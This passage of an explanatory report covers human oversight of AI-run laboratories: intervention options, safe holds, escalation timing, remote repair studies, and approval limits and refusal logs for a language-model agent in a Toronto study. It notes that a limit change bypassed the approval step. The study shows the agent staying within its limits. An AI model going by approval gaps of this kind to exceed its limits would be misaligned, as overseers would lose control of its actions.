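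Six months of these tests would produce about 13 planted faults, which is too few to compare two dashboards but enough to show whether phone calls wake operators and how long they take to reach a decision. The operators should agree to the tests beforehand without knowing the dates. During a test, the software has to intercept their commands, keep the false readings away from the optimiser and the safety cut-offs, and end the test at once if a real alert arrives.

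## Pausing, correcting and taking over an experiment

An operator who finds a fault must then choose how strongly to respond. Marking a yield as doubtful takes a few seconds and is easy to undo, whereas cutting the power can ruin a sample or create a new hazard. The table lists the options for the flow reactor, from mildest to strongest.

| Intervention | When it fits | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
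| Annotate or exclude a result | The run is over, and its trace or chromatogram looks wrong | The model, if the excluded result was genuine |
| Repeat a run | An important result may have a one-off cause, such as a bubble | 40 minutes of reactor time and some reagent |
| Change the limits or the model | The best yields lie at the edge of the range, or the intervals are too narrow | Every later run, if the change is wrong |
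| Pause after the current step | Something needs checking, and the material can wait | Samples that evaporate, settle or keep reacting |
| Safe hold | Harm is approaching, and nobody has found the cause yet | The current run, and later ones until somebody restarts |
| Manual repair | A part is blocked, loose or missing | The equipment, and the software's record of where everything is |
| Emergency stop | Somebody is in danger, or an orderly shutdown would take too long | The sample, and sometimes the equipment |

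An operator should take the most urgent of these actions first, regardless of the order listed. If solvent is in the drip tray, the operator has to stop the pumps and can annotate results later.

Pausing is riskier than it looks because it is unsafe after some steps. Once the reactor's sample has reached the chromatograph and solvent has replaced the mixture in the tube, the reactor can wait for hours. If it pauses just after the pumps have filled the tube, the mixture keeps reacting in the heat. The developers should therefore mark the steps after which a pause is safe, and the pause button should show which of these steps comes next and when.

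### Why an instant stop can do harm

Cutting the power stops the pumps at once, but the metal around the tube stays hot. Suppose the reactor is at 110 °C in a room at 20 °C, and the temperature difference shrinks by 63% every 40 minutes. Liquid that would normally have left the tube within 10 minutes then stays above 80 °C for 16 minutes after the power is cut. The product may decompose, and as the tube cools, dissolved material may crystallise and block it. Flushing with solvent before switching off the heater avoids both problems, as long as liquid can still flow through the tube.

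Pausing a reaction in a stirred flask can be dangerous if it stops the stirrer and the cooling, because the reaction may go on producing heat. Suppose a litre of solution still contains enough unreacted material to release 100 kilojoules, and warming it by 1 °C takes 1.8 kilojoules. If no heat escapes, the temperature rises by about 56 °C. A solution at 80 °C would reach about 136 °C, above the boiling point of many solvents. It may be safer to stop adding reagent but leave the stirring and cooling on.

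An instant stop is right when a robot arm is about to hit someone. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, allows an emergency stop either to cut the power immediately or to bring the machine to a controlled stop first. A laboratory could therefore cut power to the robot's motors at once while a separate circuit keeps the cooling and ventilation running.

Software labels can also confuse operators. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* describes a system whose "E-STOP" button blocks new submissions but, like the Stop control, lets a running injection finish. "Stop new work" would be a clearer label, because a person standing beside a moving machine needs to know which button stops it.

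### A time budget for the night

In the 02:00 pressure alert, the forecast gave about 60 minutes until the reactor reached its 6-bar limit, with a range of 45 to 80. A cautious plan uses the shortest time. If flushing takes 10 minutes and the laboratory wants a 5-minute margin, the latest safe start is:

time to harm − time the hold takes − margin = 45 − 10 − 5 = 30 minutes

The flush therefore has to begin by 02:30, which is why the alert gave that as the default. Whether a person can decide before then depends on who answers the phone. The figures below are assumptions, with each person in the escalation chain getting five minutes to answer:

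| Minutes after the alert | First person answers | Second person answers | Third person answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the phone, at the latest | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Get up and log in | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Find the cause | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Send the command | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **21** | **26** | **31** |

The first two people can act in time, but the third would be a minute late. With the 80% answer rate assumed earlier, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the first two will answer. Waiting for a person makes sense here, with the automatic hold as a backup. If somebody is still diagnosing the problem at 02:30, the hold should begin anyway unless they have explicitly postponed it.

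Other faults leave less time:

| Fault | Shortest time to harm | Hold and margin | Latest start | Can the first person decide in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid slowly blocks the tube | 45 min | 15 min | 30 min | Yes |
| Temperature is 20 °C below its limit and rising by 1 °C a minute | 20 min | 10 min | 10 min | No |
| One pump stops, and solid can form within 12 minutes | 12 min | 12 min | At once | No |
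| Doubtful yield will enter the model in a minute | 1 min | None | 1 min | No |

For the last three, the hold has to come before the phone call. For the yield, the hold applies only to the data and has almost no downside.

A laboratory should replace these assumed reply times with its own, using the slow replies rather than the average. It also has to check how long the hold stays safe. A hold from Friday at 18:00 to Monday at 08:00 lasts 62 hours, and a solvent that is harmless in the tube overnight might damage a seal in that time.

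### Restarting where the work stopped

A pause wastes less if the software has an exact record of how far the experiment had got. VERID, the system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, keeps a record of every plate, pipette tip and liquid volume, and the record survives a fault. In one test, a communication failure interrupted work on the last of four dyes, and the system continued from that point without repeating the first three. In another, an instrument error occurred after all the pipetting. The agent took the plate out of the reader, calibrated the reader while it was empty, and finished the measurement without preparing new samples.

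Both tests used dye and water, which don't change much while they sit. A reacting sample can be a different mixture an hour later, even if the recorded volume is still correct.

Manual repairs can also make the software's record of the equipment wrong. An operator who tops up a bottle or moves a vial has to record the change in the software, or it will continue the experiment from out-of-date information. After a repair to the flow reactor, the restart screen could ask the operator to confirm the bottle levels, valve positions and sample locations. The operator should then do a control run before any new yield enters the model. The control run takes 40 minutes, but it can show whether clearing the blockage knocked a fitting loose.

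### Repairing a laboratory from a distance

An operator at home needs a robot arm to pick up a dropped vial. Wu and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tested how well people control such an arm with a 3D mouse, a knob the user can push, tilt and twist. Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts at the three staged vial-handling faults.

The researchers compared two control modes. In the coupled mode, the knob controlled all six of the arm's movements. In the decoupled mode, the knob controlled four, and separate keys controlled the two that tilt the wrist.

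| | Coupled | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all faults | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Success, interrupted transfer | 71% | 86% |

The interrupted transfer shows why separate keys might help. The vial fitted its holder tightly, so a slight accidental tilt could jam it and trigger the arm's force limit. But with only about 43 attempts in each mode, a difference of 10 percentage points in overall success could easily be due to chance. The evidence on speed is stronger, as successful repairs took an average of 25.6 seconds less in the decoupled mode (95% confidence interval 14 to 37 seconds). That saving is small compared with a half-hour drive to the laboratory, so having an arm at all probably matters more than its control mode.

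About a quarter of the attempts failed, for reasons such as collisions, excessive force and overextending the arm. A remote repair can therefore break a vial that had only been dropped, so it is safer to put the rest of the laboratory in a safe hold before trying one.

In a second study, eight people each made 12 attempts to steer the arm around obstacles and line up its camera with a marker. They made the first six without guidance. The researchers then demonstrated two routes, one direct and one broken into simple movements, and the participants alternated between them. Attempts that followed the simple movements took about 40 seconds less than the unguided ones.

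The guided attempts always came last, so practice may explain much of this gain. Fewer than half of the attempts in the first two rounds succeeded, but everyone succeeded in the sixth, before seeing either route. Failures then reappeared when participants first tried to copy a route. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which they could have avoided by having half the participants start with guidance. The results do give operators a good reason to practise before they are on call, since a beginner's first attempt is quite likely to fail.

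### Limits set before the campaign

Much of an operator's control comes from decisions made before anything goes wrong. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a November 2026 study led from the University of Toronto, tested one way to give operators this kind of control. People prepared a plate with 28 small samples, called wells. Twenty-four compared six oxidants at four concentrations each to find which produced the most dye, and the other four were controls. A language-model agent decided the order in which an instrument measured the wells, interpreted the results and chose which measurements to repeat.

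The researcher first gave a one-time approval of the campaign's limits, including the maximum number of injections, then turned on a separate switch that let the agent act. The researcher could turn the switch off at any time, and the emergency stop overrode both the approval and the switch.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests:

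| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not switched on execution | 1 |

Only the last refusal concerned permission, and the agent responded by posting its request for the researcher to review. The other 11 prevented duplicated work and conflicts over the instrument, which is useful but provides little evidence of how the system would handle a dangerous request. The checks also don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

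The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. This is encouraging for overnight work, but all 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign, so the long unattended period hardly tested the checks. The campaign never tested the emergency stop or the ordinary Stop control.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raise the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record and bypassed the approval step. The campaign used 20 injections, so it never needed the higher limit.

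The agent did not break its limits here, and the researcher was entitled to change the plan. But the software only compares each request with the number in the record, so it would also have accepted a limit of 300 entered by mistake. An amendment form would fix this. It should show the old and new limits, require a reason and a new approval, and keep the old limit in force until someone approves the change.

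Changing a limit can also change how an agent searches. The researchers later replayed the campaign with a simulated instrument that returned the saved measurements. With tight limits, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They tried the 28-injection limit only once, but the result is a reason to tell an agent whether a higher limit is meant for thoroughness or for finding the best result sooner.

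### Adding what an expert knows

An operator may know something that the laboratory has not measured. *Human-In-the-Loop for Bayesian Autonomous Materials Phase Mapping* (Adams, McDannald and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to give this knowledge to the model. The software produces phase maps, which show what crystal structure forms at each mixture of elements. An expert can draw a region that should have one structure, or a boundary between two structures.

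The drawing adds a term to the Gaussian process's kernel:

K = β<sub>x</sub> × closeness in composition + β<sub>v</sub> × (1 if both are on the same side of the line, 0 if not)

The two β values set how much weight the composition and the expert's drawing get. Suppose two mixtures are two length scales apart in composition, so their closeness is 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. If both weights are 1, their total similarity is 1.14 out of 2 (57%) when they are on the same side of the expert's line and 0.14 out of 2 (7%) when they are on opposite sides. A measurement of one mixture then strongly affects the prediction for the other only if the expert has grouped them together.

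Adams and colleagues tested the method with existing measurements of iron, gallium and palladium alloys. They simulated 500 campaigns for each kind of input, starting each campaign with five randomly chosen measurements. They scored the maps with the Fowlkes–Mallows index, which is 1 when a map groups the materials exactly as the true map does.

| Expert input | Median score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
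| Region | 0.56 |
| Boundary | 0.53 |

Both differences were statistically significant, but the boundary made the maps slightly worse. According to the test statistics, a randomly chosen campaign with a region beat one without input about 59% of the time, while a campaign with a boundary did so 43% of the time. The boundary may have made the maps worse because a single line treats everything on each side as alike, while the software assumed five phase regions.

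In their preprint's abstract, Adams, McDannald and colleagues claimed a "significant improvement" from appropriate human input, but in the abstract of the journal version, *Human-in-the-loop for Bayesian autonomous materials phase mapping* (2024), they claimed only "an improvement". The benefit was small even though the researchers had the advantage of knowing the true map and drew lines similar to it. They also found that human input matters less as measurements accumulate.

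Experts can also narrow an experiment's goal while it runs. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning*, Chang, Amsler and colleagues (2026) used a laser to heat thin films of bismuth and titanium oxides and identified the resulting structures with X-rays. Their software cycled through 12 target structures, trying to produce more of a different one each round. After 45 rounds, the experts removed structures they judged impossible to make this way. After another 25, they kept only the three that interested them most, and the campaign ran for 50 more rounds.

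Simulations suggest that such narrowing saves time, because searching for one structure was faster than cycling through all 12. But Chang and colleagues did not run the real campaign without the experts' choices, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The software also stops looking for any structure that the experts wrongly remove.

For the flow reactor, it is safer to enter an uncertain belief as a preference than as a ban. If a chemist suspects that the product decomposes above 115 °C, the model can start with a lower predicted yield above that temperature, and one good result can correct the prediction. A hard limit at 115 °C would prevent the laboratory from testing the suspicion. Known safety limits, however, should stay fixed.

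### Keeping a fair record of interventions

A log that records only the operator's successes, or only the data that remain after deletions, will mislead whoever analyses it. Suppose yields at one setting average 70% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the operator deletes every result below 64% because a bubble probably caused it. If those results were genuine, the deletions raise the average to 71.7% and lower the standard deviation to 4.8 points, which makes the process look better and more consistent than it is. The software should keep the deleted results, along with the reason for each deletion and whether the operator had already seen the yield.

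Interventions can look effective even when they do nothing. Suppose the operator adjusts the reactor after every yield below 64%. Those yields average about 61%, and the next one would average 70% even without the adjustment, so the log would show a rise of about 9 points that the adjustment didn't cause. To judge an adjustment fairly, an analyst also needs cases where the yield was just as low and the operator left the reactor alone. For harmless adjustments, the software could provide this comparison by deciding at random whether to apply each one immediately or a few runs later.

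An entry for the 02:00 alert might read:

A pressure alert appeared at 02:00 during run 13. The on-call operator opened it at 02:09 and requested a safe hold at 02:17, giving a probable solid in the tube as the reason. The flush ran from 02:18 to 02:28. The cause has not yet been confirmed, and the yields from runs 10 to 12 are on hold. The optimiser's next planned run, at 105 °C and 1 ml/min with a ratio of 1.8, was not carried out.

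The separate times show whether a delay came from the person or the machine. The planned run lets an analyst compare the operator's choice with what the optimiser would have done. Liu and colleagues do something similar with their microscope data, checking how each choice would have changed if the software had been set a different goal. This works only one step at a time, because a different choice would have changed the data that followed. Runs chosen by a person need a label so that they are left out when analysts assess the optimiser's choices.

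The record should cover the whole laboratory. The Toronto campaign used 20 injections, but the instrument ran another 12 outside the campaign, 11 of them before the researcher approved it. The campaign's count therefore leaves out more than a third of the instrument's work. The researchers list a single log of sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions as future work. VERID already lines up its commands, equipment states and video on one timeline, and lets scientists attach notes to particular steps.

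### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
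- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to "a halt in a safe state"

A stop button that leaves a hot mixture in a sealed tube would not meet the last requirement, which is consistent with the argument for safe holds.

Most AI-controlled laboratories will not have to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 2 exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption can cover companies as well as universities, but not a system that also controls routine production. Even without the exemption, an ordinary reaction optimiser would not normally count as high-risk. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as hiring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.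 Other laws on machinery and workplace safety still apply to exempt systems.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).
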